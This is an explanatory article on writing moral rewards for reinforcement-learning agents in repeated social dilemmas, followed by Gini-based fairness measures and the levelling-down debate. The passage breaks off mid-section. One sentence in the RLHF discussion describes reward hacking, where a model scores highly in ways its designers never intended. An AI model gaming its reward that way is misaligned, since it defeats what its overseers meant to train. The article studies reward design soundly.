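# Encoding fairness, kindness and other virtues as objectives for learning agents

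## Learning agents, rewards and social dilemmas

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral considerations into the decisions of software. In one approach, a designer picks a trait such as fairness or kindness, writes it as a formula, and trains an agent by trial and error to score as high as possible on that formula. The designer has little choice about the form because the training method, reinforcement learning, uses a numerical reward rather than a description of good character. The agent receives a reward after every action, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. A designer who wants a kind agent therefore has to decide what counts as a kind act and how much reward to give it.

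In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) tried this with two players who choose between two moves and play the same game 10,000 times in a row. This is about the simplest setting possible, and it is small enough that a reader can follow the learning by hand.

### How an agent learns from a number

At each step, a reinforcement learner receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that links states to actions, and training changes that rule. In the games of Tennant and colleagues, the state consists only of the agent's and its opponent's moves in the previous round. Each move is either "cooperate" or "defect", so there are four possible states.

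Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time, and usually gives later rewards less weight. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the discounted return after step t as

r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 in the next round counts as 3, the same reward a round later as 2.7, then 2.43, and an endless run of 3s adds up to 30. With γ = 0 only the next reward would count.

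The agent cannot know its future rewards, so it has to estimate them. The method in these experiments is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of state and action, eight entries in all here. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each round the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

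R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" takes the highest entry in the table for that state. The bracketed term measures how far off the old estimate was, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct.

Tennant and colleagues set α to 0.01 and γ to 0.9, and started every entry at zero. Suppose both players cooperated in the last round. The agent now defects, the opponent cooperates again, and the reward is 4. All entries for the new state are still zero, so the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation becomes 0 + 0.01 × (4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.04. In the next round both players defect and the reward is 2, which raises the entry for defecting in that second state to 0.02. Later the agent returns to the first state and again defects against a cooperator. If nothing else has changed those two entries, the new value is 0.04 + 0.01 × (4 + 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.04),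 or about 0.0798. The small term 0.9 × 0.02 brings the reward the agent expects in the second state into its estimate for the move that led there.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry in its table would stop learning too early. After a single reward of 4 for defecting, it would never learn the reward for cooperating in the same state. The experimenters therefore made the agent act entirely at random at first and lowered the share of random moves to zero over the 10,000 rounds. When there are too many states to list in a table, designers use a neural network to estimate the values, which can also produce estimates for states that never came up in training.

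The update formula works the same way wherever R comes from, so a designer can use R to encode a moral aim. Rewarding the agent with its own payoff from each round of a game makes it selfish, but the designer can instead compute a different reward from the same round. The papers call the payoff the extrinsic reward and the substitute the intrinsic reward, after a distinction in psychology between the pay for a job and the enjoyment of it. "Intrinsic" is a little misleading, since the designer writes that reward, and "moral reward" is plainer. The designer can also use a weighted sum of the two, so that the agent pursues both its task and the moral aim.

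When researchers train an agent on a moral reward instead of the game payoffs, they still measure the payoffs, because the agent can earn a high moral reward while the players, including itself, receive low payoffs.

### Three games

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, or is afraid to cooperate, and everyone loses if all act that way. Tennant and colleagues used three classic examples. In each, both players choose at the same moment and without communicating. The payoffs for the first and the second player are:

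| Moves | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 4 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 1 | 5, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Researchers say that players defect out of greed or fear. These terms refer to two comparisons in the payoff table, not to emotions, which a program with eight stored numbers does not have. Greed means that defecting against a cooperator gives a higher reward than cooperating with one. Fear means that cooperating with a defector gives a lower reward than defecting in return.

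In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates or defects. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 2 and cooperating earns 1. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 1 + 2p on average and defecting earns 2 + 2p, so defecting is better by one point for any p. Yet two players who both defect earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

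In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, somebody has to do an unwelcome job and each player would prefer the other to do it. The game involves greed (5 against 4) but no fear, since a player who expects the other to shirk does better to volunteer (2) than to leave the job undone (1). If the other player volunteers with probability p, cooperating earns 2 + 2p on average and defecting earns 1 + 4p, so defecting is better only when p is greater than 1/2. If both players defect because they expect the other to volunteer, each gets 1, the lowest payoff in the table.

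In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player gains nothing by defecting on a reliable partner. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can go after a hare alone. A hunter who defects on a cooperating partner earns 4 instead of 5, one who cooperates with a defecting partner earns 1, and if both defect, each earns 2. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 1 + 4p on average and defecting earns 2 + 2p, so cooperating earns more when p is above one half. The difficulty is therefore whether each hunter trusts the other enough to cooperate. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) write in their survey, *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, that in all three games the rational strategies miss the better joint outcome. That is too strong for the Stag Hunt, because a selfish player who is confident that the other will cooperate does best by cooperating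 too.

Repeating the game can change which choice is best, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. With γ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 30 to each player. Defecting once against a partner who then defects for ever is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. A selfish agent with enough foresight should therefore cooperate with such a partner. Tennant and colleagues note in the survey that, in practice, selfish learners still often settle into defection, while people who play these games in experiments find ways to cooperate. One difficulty is that both players learn at the same time, so each faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing.

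A moral reward changes one agent's reward without changing the game's payoffs. If the reward is, for example, the sum of both players' payoffs, the Prisoner's Dilemma is no longer a dilemma for that agent, because cooperating earns it a reward of 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 5 instead of 4 against a defector. A selfish opponent is still rewarded only for its own payoff. It can keep defecting and collect 4 a round while the moral agent's own payoff stays at 1, and the moral agent's reward gives it no reason to stop cooperating.

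Tennant and colleagues call such games "stark simplifications of reality". The games are useful because they reduce the conflict between private and common interest to four pairs of numbers, so anyone can check how a given reward changes it. The same conflict arises in larger groups, as with pollution, where each person contributes a little and everyone bears the total.

### What ethical theory supplies

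Reward designers borrow from three families of ethical theory, and they take only a little from each.

In consequentialism, the morality of an act depends on its results. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, defines the right act as the one that maximises total utility for everyone. A designer can turn consequentialism into an objective by calculating the total of the players' payoffs, the gap between them, or the smallest of them. Philosophers have long objected that such a standard can justify sacrificing a few people for the good of the majority.

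Deontological (duty-based) ethics, which goes back to Kant, classifies acts themselves as required, permitted or forbidden. A designer can encode it in an agent's reward by attaching a fixed bonus or penalty to a move in a given situation, regardless of the consequences. For example, the agent might be penalized for defecting against someone who has just cooperated. An agent trained this way may follow a narrow norm and still produce bad results.

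Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from the agent's character, from traits such as fairness or care. It does not give the designer a new kind of reward formula. Tennant and colleagues compute their equality reward from payoffs, which makes it consequence-based, and their kindness reward from the act, which makes it norm-based. Virtue ethics does add the idea that a single agent can have several virtues and weigh them differently from another agent, which suggests rewards with more than one component. Aristotle required more than right behaviour, and such formulas do not capture his other requirements.

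The technique can be used with whichever of these a designer picks. In the survey, Tennant and colleagues treat moral values as interchangeable and set aside the question of who should choose them. That is a reasonable limit for a paper on method, but it means that successfully training an agent on a value is no evidence that the value was a good choice.

### Between written rules and learned values

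Researchers usually sort work on machine morality into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, a division that *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) credits to Allen, Smit and Wallach in 2005. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes top-down approaches as starting with a suitable moral theory and then looking for algorithms that can implement it. These approaches appeal because they offer control. Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that an agent stays within its written rules, and regulators can read those rules.

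Tennant and colleagues use Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a running example of where fixed rules go wrong. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being, but nobody has managed to define harm for a machine that could face any situation. Rules can also conflict. In Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot sent to fetch a chemical circles the pool endlessly because going closer would endanger it and turning back would disobey an order, which leaves its human colleagues in great danger. Experimenters have since reported similar deadlocks in real "ethical" robots. A strict ranking of the rules would resolve such deadlocks, but people disagree about the ranking.

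Bottom-up approaches use no written principles. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a model that learned to predict moral judgements from 1.7 million human annotations. The most widespread bottom-up method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a language model's outputs and the model is trained further using their rankings. RLHF can capture things that nobody knows how to write down. For example, developers have used it to make language models less toxic without defining toxicity for every possible sentence. But the values stay implicit in the rankings, the people ranking disagree with one another, and the model may learn to score highly in ways its designers never intended, which is known as reward hacking.

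A moral reward combines a principle written by a person with trial-and-error learning, through which the agent works out how to act on it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi called their experiments bottom-up in the paper on social dilemmas and hybrid in the survey. "Hybrid" fits better, since the formula is in place before learning begins. Hybrids differ in how much they leave to learning. Tennant and colleagues put a supervisor program at the strict end, where it checks each proposed action against norms in formal logic and lets the learner choose only among those that pass. Constitutional AI is at the loose end, with language models judging another model's answers against principles in ordinary English. *HAVA* (2025) describes an agent whose norms come partly from written rules and partly from data. The agent's reputation scales the reward for its ordinary task, which pushes it to follow the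 norms.

*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, a 2025 position paper by the same three researchers, gives advocates' two main arguments for moral rewards over RLHF, which are that the approach is transparent and cost-effective. It saves the cost of having a crowd of people rank outputs. Anyone can read the formula and see what the designer rewarded, which is harder to see from a pile of rankings, but the formula doesn't show what the agent learned from it. An inspector can read the policy directly when it is a table of eight entries, but when it is a neural network, only tests will show whether the behaviour matches the formula.

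The main drawback of written rewards is that somebody must specify them for a particular environment, whereas RLHF works from language data on any subject, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) acknowledge in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. A game has a list of moves and a payoff for everyone affected, but when an assistant drafts a letter, no one has marked which sentences count as cooperating or scored the result for the reader. The survey by Tennant and colleagues lists as an open question how to obtain such a reward in open-ended tasks without giving up control over the principle in it. The position paper adds that written rewards are simple and inflexible, and cannot adapt to users who want different things. It proposes combining them with reward models learned from people, so that the written values serve as a foundation and the learned part follows each user's preferences.

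## Choosing what to reward: outcomes or acts

A designer can base a moral reward on what the players received in a round or on what the agent did. In their paper on social dilemmas, Tennant and colleagues wrote five formulas that cover both options. All five favour cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma at least some of the time, for different reasons. The formula that rewards equality also gives a perfect score when both players defect.

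### The five formulas

Let m be the agent's own payoff in a round and o the other player's. The utilitarian reward adds them:

m + o

The equality reward divides the gap between the payoffs by their sum and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − |m − o| / (m + o)

An equal split scores 1, and the score falls to 0 when one player gets everything. Tennant and colleagues describe the score as a two-player variation of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The formula is undefined if the payoffs add up to zero, which never happens in their three games.

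The deontological reward leaves payoffs out and penalises one combination of moves:

−ξ if the agent defects and the other player cooperated in the previous round; otherwise 0

The kindness reward depends on a single move:

ξ if the agent cooperates; otherwise 0

The symbol ξ (xi) is a fixed amount, which Tennant and colleagues set to 5, the highest payoff in any of the games, to give the agent a strong signal. The exact amount matters little when the agent has no other reward, because doubling every reward does not change which move earns more. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) reused both formulas and found that smaller values of ξ did not affect the overall results.

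The mixed reward is a weighted sum of two of the others:

β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness

The weight β lies between 0 and 1. The researchers scaled the kindness bonus down from 5 to 1 for this formula so that both parts have the same range, and they set β to 0.5 in their main experiments.

The utilitarian reward counts only two players' points from one round, and the deontological reward contains a single duty. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents implement "very simplified forms of ethical systems".

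### Two ways of sorting them

The researchers classify each reward by what it depends on and by where the moral standard comes from.

| Reward | Type | Source of the standard | Facts the formula uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Consequence-based | External or internal | Both payoffs |
| Deontological | Norm-based | External | Own move, other's previous move |
| Equality | Consequence-based | Internal | Both payoffs |
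| Kindness | Norm-based | Internal | Own move |
| Mixed | Both | Internal | Both payoffs, own move |

The two types of reward respond differently when the payoffs change. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma earned 6 points instead of 4, with all other payoffs unchanged. The players' combined payoff would then be 7, against 6 for mutual cooperation, so the utilitarian reward would now favour defecting against a cooperator. The kindness bonus and the deontological penalty would not change.

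"External" means that the standard comes from society's norms, and "internal" that it comes from the agent's own values. This distinction is much weaker, because nothing in the formulas corresponds to it, and in every case the agent receives a number from code that the designer wrote. The 2023 paper allows the utilitarian reward to be either. In the text of the 2024 paper, Tennant and colleagues call it external because it depends on consequences in the environment, yet they call the equality reward internal even though it depends on the same two payoffs. The label reflects which philosophical tradition inspired the reward.

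Without the labels, the two "virtues" are one consequence-based formula and one norm-based formula, and the mixed reward combines them in one agent.

The classification also doesn't depend on whether a reward is good. The 2024 paper adds an anti-social counterpart to each of the four single rewards: the negative of the total payoff, a bonus for defecting against someone who has just cooperated, a reward for inequality, and a bonus for defecting against anyone. The researchers call the last one "aggression" and, like kindness, classify it as an internal norm.

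Some philosophers would object to calling a penalty a norm. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out that "good" and "bad" come in degrees while "right" and "wrong" do not. Because a reward is a number and also comes in degrees, they argue that it can express how good an action is, or how strong the reason for it is, but not that the action is forbidden. In their analysis an action can still count as right, but only because it belongs to the policy that earns the most moral reward overall.

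A penalty deters an agent from breaking a rule only if it exceeds what the agent gains by breaking it. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues trained a language model on its game payoff minus a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. In their version of the game, defecting gains 1 point in a single round, so the penalty is large enough. If defecting gained 4 points, the same penalty would be too small. A designer who wants a strict prohibition has to remove the move from the agent's options, as the supervisor programs described earlier do.

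### The rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs from the 2023 paper, the formulas give the following rewards. The deontological reward has two columns because it depends on the other player's move in the previous round.

| Moves in this round | Payoffs (agent, other) | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness | Mixed (β = 0.5) | Deontological, other cooperated last round | Deontological, other defected last round |
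| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent cooperates, other defects | 1, 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent defects, other cooperates | 4, 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | −5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0 |

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperation is the better move whatever the other player does, because it lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. The kindness reward favors cooperation by a wider margin, since cooperating always earns 5 and defecting always earns nothing. Neither reward gives the agent a reason to stop cooperating with a persistent defector.

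The equality reward produces a different game, in which the agent's best move is to match the other player. The agent scores 1 if both players cooperate or both defect, and 0.4 otherwise. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 0.4 + 0.6p on average and defecting earns 1 − 0.6p, so cooperating is better only when p is above one half. When the players match, the reward is the same whether they get 3 points each or 2 points each. The difference can be larger in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where 4 points each and 1 point each both score 1. The agent also scores 0.4 whether it cheats the other player (4 points against 1) or is cheated (1 against 4).

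A designer can break the tie by rewarding a different outcome. One option that Tennant and colleagues list in their survey is the smaller of the two payoffs. It is based on the "veil of ignorance", the idea of choosing a distribution without knowing which share will be one's own. In the table's order, this reward is 3, 1, 1 and 2. Matching the other player's move is still best, but mutual cooperation now earns a higher reward than mutual defection.

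The deontological reward never rises above zero. After the other player has cooperated, defecting earns −5 and cooperating earns 0. After the other player has defected, both moves earn 0, so the reward favours neither forgiving nor retaliating. This holds even when the agent counts future rewards, because it can avoid all later penalties by cooperating from the next round on. Both moves therefore have a best possible return of zero, and a Q-learning table that starts at zero keeps both entries there. Yet in the simulations, the deontological agents went on cooperating with selfish opponents that always defected. The reward cannot explain this behaviour, and a likely explanation is how the program chooses between tied entries.

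### Mixing equality with kindness

When the other player cooperates, both parts of the mixed reward favor cooperating, which earns β + (1 − β) = 1 at any weight, while defecting earns 0.4β. The two parts conflict when the other player defects. Cooperating is then kind but produces an unequal result, so it earns 0.4β + (1 − β) = 1 − 0.6β, while defecting is unkind but produces an equal result, so it earns β. These rewards are equal at β = 0.625. Above that weight, an agent that looks only at the current round should answer defection with defection. At the weight of 0.5 used in the main experiments, it should cooperate even with a defector, for a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

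In an appendix, Tennant and colleagues tried other weights and found that only very high values of β made the agent more defensive and less cooperative. This seems to conflict with the calculated threshold of 0.625, probably in part because the calculation assumes the agent is sure the other player will defect. If the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting is better only when p is below (1.6β − 1) / (1.2β). That limit is about 0.29 for β = 0.8 and 0.41 for β = 0.9, and it reaches one half only at β = 1. Both players begin training with random moves, so p starts at one half and cooperating is initially better at every weight below 1. Against opponents that keep cooperating, the agent would have no reason to switch.

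The switching point also depends on choices unrelated to ethics. If the researchers had left the kindness bonus at 5 instead of scaling it to 1, the agent would have started answering defection with defection at a weight of about 0.89. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where a lone cooperator gets 2 and the defector 5, the switch comes at 0.7 even with the scaled bonus. Giving equality and kindness equal weight therefore doesn't mean the same thing across games or reward units.

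Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, make this a general criticism of composite rewards. Moral aims typically have no common scale, so their sum depends on how each is scaled, and it can hide conflicts between them. They recommend giving the agent a separate reward for each aim. In the example above, cooperating with a defector would score 0.4 for equality and 1 for kindness, while defecting in return would score 1 and 0. Neither move is better on both counts, which is clear from the pairs but not from the combined scores of 0.7 and 0.5. Knoks and Slavkovik also prefer separate rewards, because a single number allows an action to be good in only one respect. They are more critical of formulas that combine moral penalties with rewards for an ordinary task, because these leave no separate moral standard for judging the agent.

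Keeping rewards separate still does not settle what the agent should do when they conflict. Ghasemi and Crowley concede that the choice between policies is underdetermined when several remain and none is better than another on every count. Someone has to weight or rank the aims, but keeping the rewards separate leaves that decision visible.

### What someone has to measure outside a game

A game program has access to both players' payoffs and moves, so all five formulas are equally easy to compute. In other settings, they require very different amounts of information. Tennant and colleagues use this as a practical argument for norms in their paper on language models, since the utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs, or a reliable estimate of them, while the deontological reward requires only remembering the other player's last move. The kindness reward needs even less information,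 only the agent's own move.

Suppose delivery robots from two companies keep meeting in a narrow corridor, and giving way counts as cooperating. One company can compute a kindness bonus from its own robot's log. For the deontological penalty, its robot must also recognise the other robot and remember whether that robot gave way last time. The utilitarian and equality rewards require knowing how much the delay hurts each company, measured in the same unit. The other company may not share its figure, and if it does, it can gain by exaggerating.

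The need to know both sides' payoffs is easier to meet if training takes place in a simulation. The program that computes the reward needs the payoffs, but the trained agent can choose a move without them. Tennant and colleagues' agents saw only the previous round's moves, even when their reward depended on both payoffs. A company could therefore train its robot with simulated delays for both sides, then use it where it sees only what the other robot does. The simulated delays would have to be realistic, and the company would need both sides' real delays if the robot continued to learn at work.

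Norm-based rewards can reinforce acts that hinder others. This problem does not arise in the three games, because each has a move labelled "cooperate" that always raises the other player's payoff, so a bonus for that move always rewards helping. In the corridor, however, a robot that gives way by backing into a doorway may block a third party and still collect its bonus. To avoid this, the designer has to specify which acts count as giving way, and will normally do so by considering how those acts affect others. A norm-based reward spares the designer from measuring consequences in every round, but the designer still has to judge them when writing the rule.

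## Measuring equality: the Gini coefficient and its alternatives

The Gini coefficient compares payoffs with each other and ignores how large they are, as does the equality reward that Tennant and colleagues based on it. Economists use the coefficient to describe inequality of income or wealth in groups of any size. Designers of learning agents have adopted it for the same purpose, and they also use several alternatives that take the size of the payoffs into account. The choice matters because training pushes an agent towards whatever scores well on the measure, including outcomes that leave everyone poor.

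### The Gini coefficient

The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published the coefficient in 1912. To compute it, take every pair of people, add up the gaps between their payoffs, and divide by the number of people times the total payoff:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / (n × total)

Here n is the number of people and xᵢ is the payoff of person i. Suppose four people receive 1, 2, 3 and 6. The gaps between the six pairs of people are 1, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, which add up to 16, and the total payoff is 12. The coefficient is therefore 16 / (4 × 12), or one third.

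Textbooks often define the same number with a graph. The Lorenz curve plots the share of the total that goes to the poorest part of the group. In the example, the poorest quarter has 1/12 of the total, the poorest half has 3/12 and the poorest three quarters have 6/12. If everyone had the same amount, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal, which is again one third.

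The coefficient is 0 when all payoffs are equal, but its highest value depends on the size of the group. When one person has everything, n − 1 pairs have a gap as large as the total and the other pairs have no gap, so G = (n − 1)/n. That is 0.99 for a hundred people, 0.75 for four and only 0.5 for two. For two players with payoffs m and o, the formula reduces to

G = |m − o| / (2(m + o))

This cannot exceed one half, because the gap between two payoffs that are zero or more is never larger than their sum.

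Multiplying G by n/(n − 1) makes its maximum 1 for every group size. For two players the factor is 2, so the rescaled coefficient is |m − o| / (m + o), and the equality reward is 1 minus that. When one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 4 and the other gets 1, the plain coefficient is 0.3, the rescaled one is 0.6 and the equality reward is 0.4.

A drawback of rescaling is that it makes the coefficient depend on group size. If a second pair with payoffs of 4 and 1 joins the first, the plain coefficient stays at 0.3, which seems right, since the proportions of rich and poor have not changed. The rescaled coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A designer who compares groups of different sizes should therefore check which version the code uses.

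Both versions are scale invariant, meaning that they stay the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number. Payoffs of 40 and 10 are as unequal as payoffs of 4 and 1. Adding the same amount to every payoff does change the result. For example, adding 10 to payoffs of 4 and 1 gives 14 and 11, which lowers the rescaled coefficient from 0.6 to 0.12.

The coefficient also responds to transfers. If the person with 6 in the group of four gives one point to the person with 1, G falls from 0.33 to 0.21. The size of the drop depends on how many places in the ranking separate the giver from the receiver, not on how poor the receiver is. Moving half a point from the person with 6 to the person with 3 lowers G by about 0.02, and so does moving half a point from the person with 2 to the person with 1. For the same reason, very different groups can have the same coefficient. Payoffs of 0, 3,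 4 and 5 also give a G of 0.33, although one person has nothing.

### Zero and negative payoffs

The Gini formula divides by the total payoff, so it is undefined when everyone gets zero and misleading when the total is negative. This is a minor problem in income statistics but a serious one in reinforcement learning, where designers often use negative rewards as penalties.

Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes nothing for a selfish player, because the gain from defecting stays the same, but it breaks the equality reward. Mutual cooperation now gives each player 0, mutual defection gives each −1, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 while the cooperator gets −2. The equality reward for mutual cooperation becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Mutual defection still scores 1, but defecting on a cooperator scores 1 − 3/(−1) = 4, so an agent trained on this reward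 would learn to seek the most unequal outcome in the game.

The designer can add a constant to make every payoff positive, but the larger the constant, the less a given gap in payoffs lowers the equality score. With 10 added to the original payoffs, cheating the other player scores 0.88 for equality instead of 0.4, and an agent that also has other rewards would have much less reason to avoid cheating.

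### Three allocations compared

Suppose an agent can give two people one of three pairs of payoffs: 12 and 2, 6 and 6, or 2 and 2. The table shows how each pair scores on six measures. "Equality" is 1 minus the rescaled Gini coefficient. Nash welfare is based on the product of the payoffs. The generalized Gini is a weighted sum of the payoffs that gives the worse-off person's payoff more weight, here 2/3 against 1/3.

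| Measure | (12, 2) | (6, 6) | (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Equality | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Equality × total | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 24 | 36 | 4 |
| Generalized Gini (2/3, 1/3) | 5.33 | 6 | 2 |

Only the total ranks (12, 2) first. Equality gives (6, 6) and (2, 2) the same score, and it ranks (2, 2) above (12, 2), although one person has 10 points fewer under (2, 2) and nobody has more. The minimum and equality times total both score (12, 2) and (2, 2) the same, so an agent trained on either would have no reason to prevent the loss of those 10 points. The total, the product and the generalized Gini all fall when those points are lost.

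A fall in the Gini coefficient can easily be mistaken for fairness, as an example in *TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows. In its simulated economy, a government agent learns to set taxes. When the task is to reduce inequality, the agent's reward is the negative of the product of the Gini coefficients of income and wealth. Mi and colleagues illustrate the effect of taxes with two households, whose wealth falls from 1040.1 and 151.2 to 416.4 and 100.7 under a heavy wealth tax. The Gini coefficient of wealth falls from 0.373 to about 0.305, which they describe as "promoting social equity", but the poorer household has lost a third of its wealth. The illustration does not show how the government spends the tax money. Spending it on the poorer household could justify the tax, but the reward does not require this. Equality times total wealth would have fallen from about 302 to 201.

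Multiplying the two coefficients has another side effect. If incomes are exactly equal, the reward reaches its maximum of zero however unequal wealth is.

### The levelling-down objection

Going from (12, 2) to (2, 2) is a case of levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better off worse off without benefiting anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases against egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. Blinding everyone who can see would do nothing for the blind, but on this view it would be good in one way because it would end the inequality between sighted and blind people, a conclusion many people find impossible to believe.

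Egalitarians usually answer that they value other things besides equality, including how well people's lives go, so they can condemn the blinding as far worse overall. Parfit (2012) considers this answer too easy. A moral theory's overall verdicts can be acceptable even if the theory is wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. Egalitarians therefore still have to explain what is good about levelling down.

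Larry Temkin, a philosopher who defends egalitarianism, argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that one can resist the levelling down objection. The objection rests on the idea that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. But many people think it bad when cruel people live better lives than kind ones, even if no one would gain from a change. In *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014), Temkin describes the egalitarian's basic concern as comparative fairness, which means that it is unfair for one person to be worse off than another who is no more deserving. On this view, someone can consistently judge (2, 2) to be fairer than (12, 2) and also much worse.

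Other egalitarians avoid the objection by holding that inequality is unjust only if someone acted wrongly in producing it. If wind scatters what would have been equal shares, no one has done wrong, so these egalitarians have no reason to level down. Their view depends on how an inequality came about, which none of the six measures takes into account. A designer who shares this view would need something closer to a norm-based reward, such as a penalty for handing out unequal shares.

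Parfit's own alternative, the priority view, drops equality as an aim. A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever anyone else has. Parfit compared this to the way people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, but not because others are lower down. On the priority view, levelling down is in no way good, because it benefits no one. A designer can encode this view by transforming each payoff so that every further point adds less than the one before, and then adding up the results. The logarithm is one such transformation, and the sum of the logarithms ranks allocations in the same order as the product of the payoffs, so Nash welfare fits the priority view.

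The generalized Gini does not fit the priority view, because its weights depend on people's rank. Raising one person from 4 to 5 adds 2/3 to the score if the other person has 6, but only 1/3 if the other has 2. If the score is the sum of logarithms, the gain is 0.22 in both cases. Temkin argues in *Equality, priority or what?* that priority is no substitute for equality. An egalitarian can point out that a formula based only on each person's own level does not measure unfairness between people.

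How much this dispute matters to a designer depends on the formula. For two people, the generalized Gini with weights 2/3 and 1/3 equals the average payoff minus one sixth of the gap. (Inequity aversion, discussed later with the experiments, subtracts similar gaps from one agent's own payoff.) Levelling (12, 2) down to (2, 2) removes a penalty of 1.67 but lowers the average by 5, so the overall score falls. An egalitarian can call the change good in one respect but bad overall, and a critic can ask what is good about it, but training uses only the overall score. If equality is the only reward, lowering the average doesn't reduce the reward, and the agent will level down whenever that is the easiest way to close a gap.

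### What equality times total rewards

A common remedy is to multiply equality by the total payoff, so that an agent cannot score well by making everyone poor. The AI Economist, a simulated tax system that the next section describes, uses this objective. Expanding the product gives a weighted sum of payoffs, with weights that are unexpected for a formula that seems to balance the two aims evenly.

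With the rescaled Gini coefficient, equality times total is

total − (sum of gaps) / (n − 1)

Put the people in order from the poorest, at rank 1, to the richest, at rank n. The person at rank k is ahead of k − 1 people and behind n − k. In the sum of gaps, that person's payoff therefore appears k − 1 times with a plus sign and n − k times with a minus sign, or 2k − n − 1 times on balance. The weight of the payoff in the whole expression is

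1 − (2k − n − 1)/(n − 1) = 2(n − k)/(n − 1)

The richest person (k = n) has a weight of zero. In a group of four, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, so payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 6 score 2 + 2.67 + 2 + 0 = 6.67. If the richest person's payoff falls from 6 to 3, the score is still 6.67.

For two people the weights are 2 and 0, so equality times total is twice the smaller payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this product is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 2 when one player cheats the other. An agent trained on it would learn the same behaviour as one rewarded with the minimum, so including the total to encourage productivity would give no credit for the richer player's output.

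With the plain Gini coefficient, the kth-poorest person has a weight of (2n − 2k + 1)/n, so the richest person keeps a weight of 1/n. In a group of four the weights are 7/4, 5/4, 3/4 and 1/4, so the richest person's loss of 3 points lowers the score from 8 to 7.25. For two people the weights are 3/2 and 1/2, and the three allocations score 9, 12 and 4 instead of 4, 12 and 4. The rescaling therefore determines whether an agent has any reason to protect the richest person's payoff. Even with the plain coefficient, that reason is weak in a group of a hundred, where the richest person's payoff has a weight of 0.01 and the poorest person's has 1.99.

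Economists have long known that the coefficient is based on such a weighted sum. Creedy and Subramanian, in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements*, start from a welfare function that weights incomes by reverse rank, so that in a group of four the poorest income counts four times and the richest once. For two people the weights are 2 and 1, or 2/3 and 1/3 after dividing by their sum, as in the table of allocations. The plain coefficient gives slightly different weights, 3/4 and 1/4, and the difference shrinks as the group grows.

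### Three conditions for a fair measure

Researchers who train agents to serve several users at once have mostly settled on three conditions for fairness. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer call them efficiency, impartiality and equity in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

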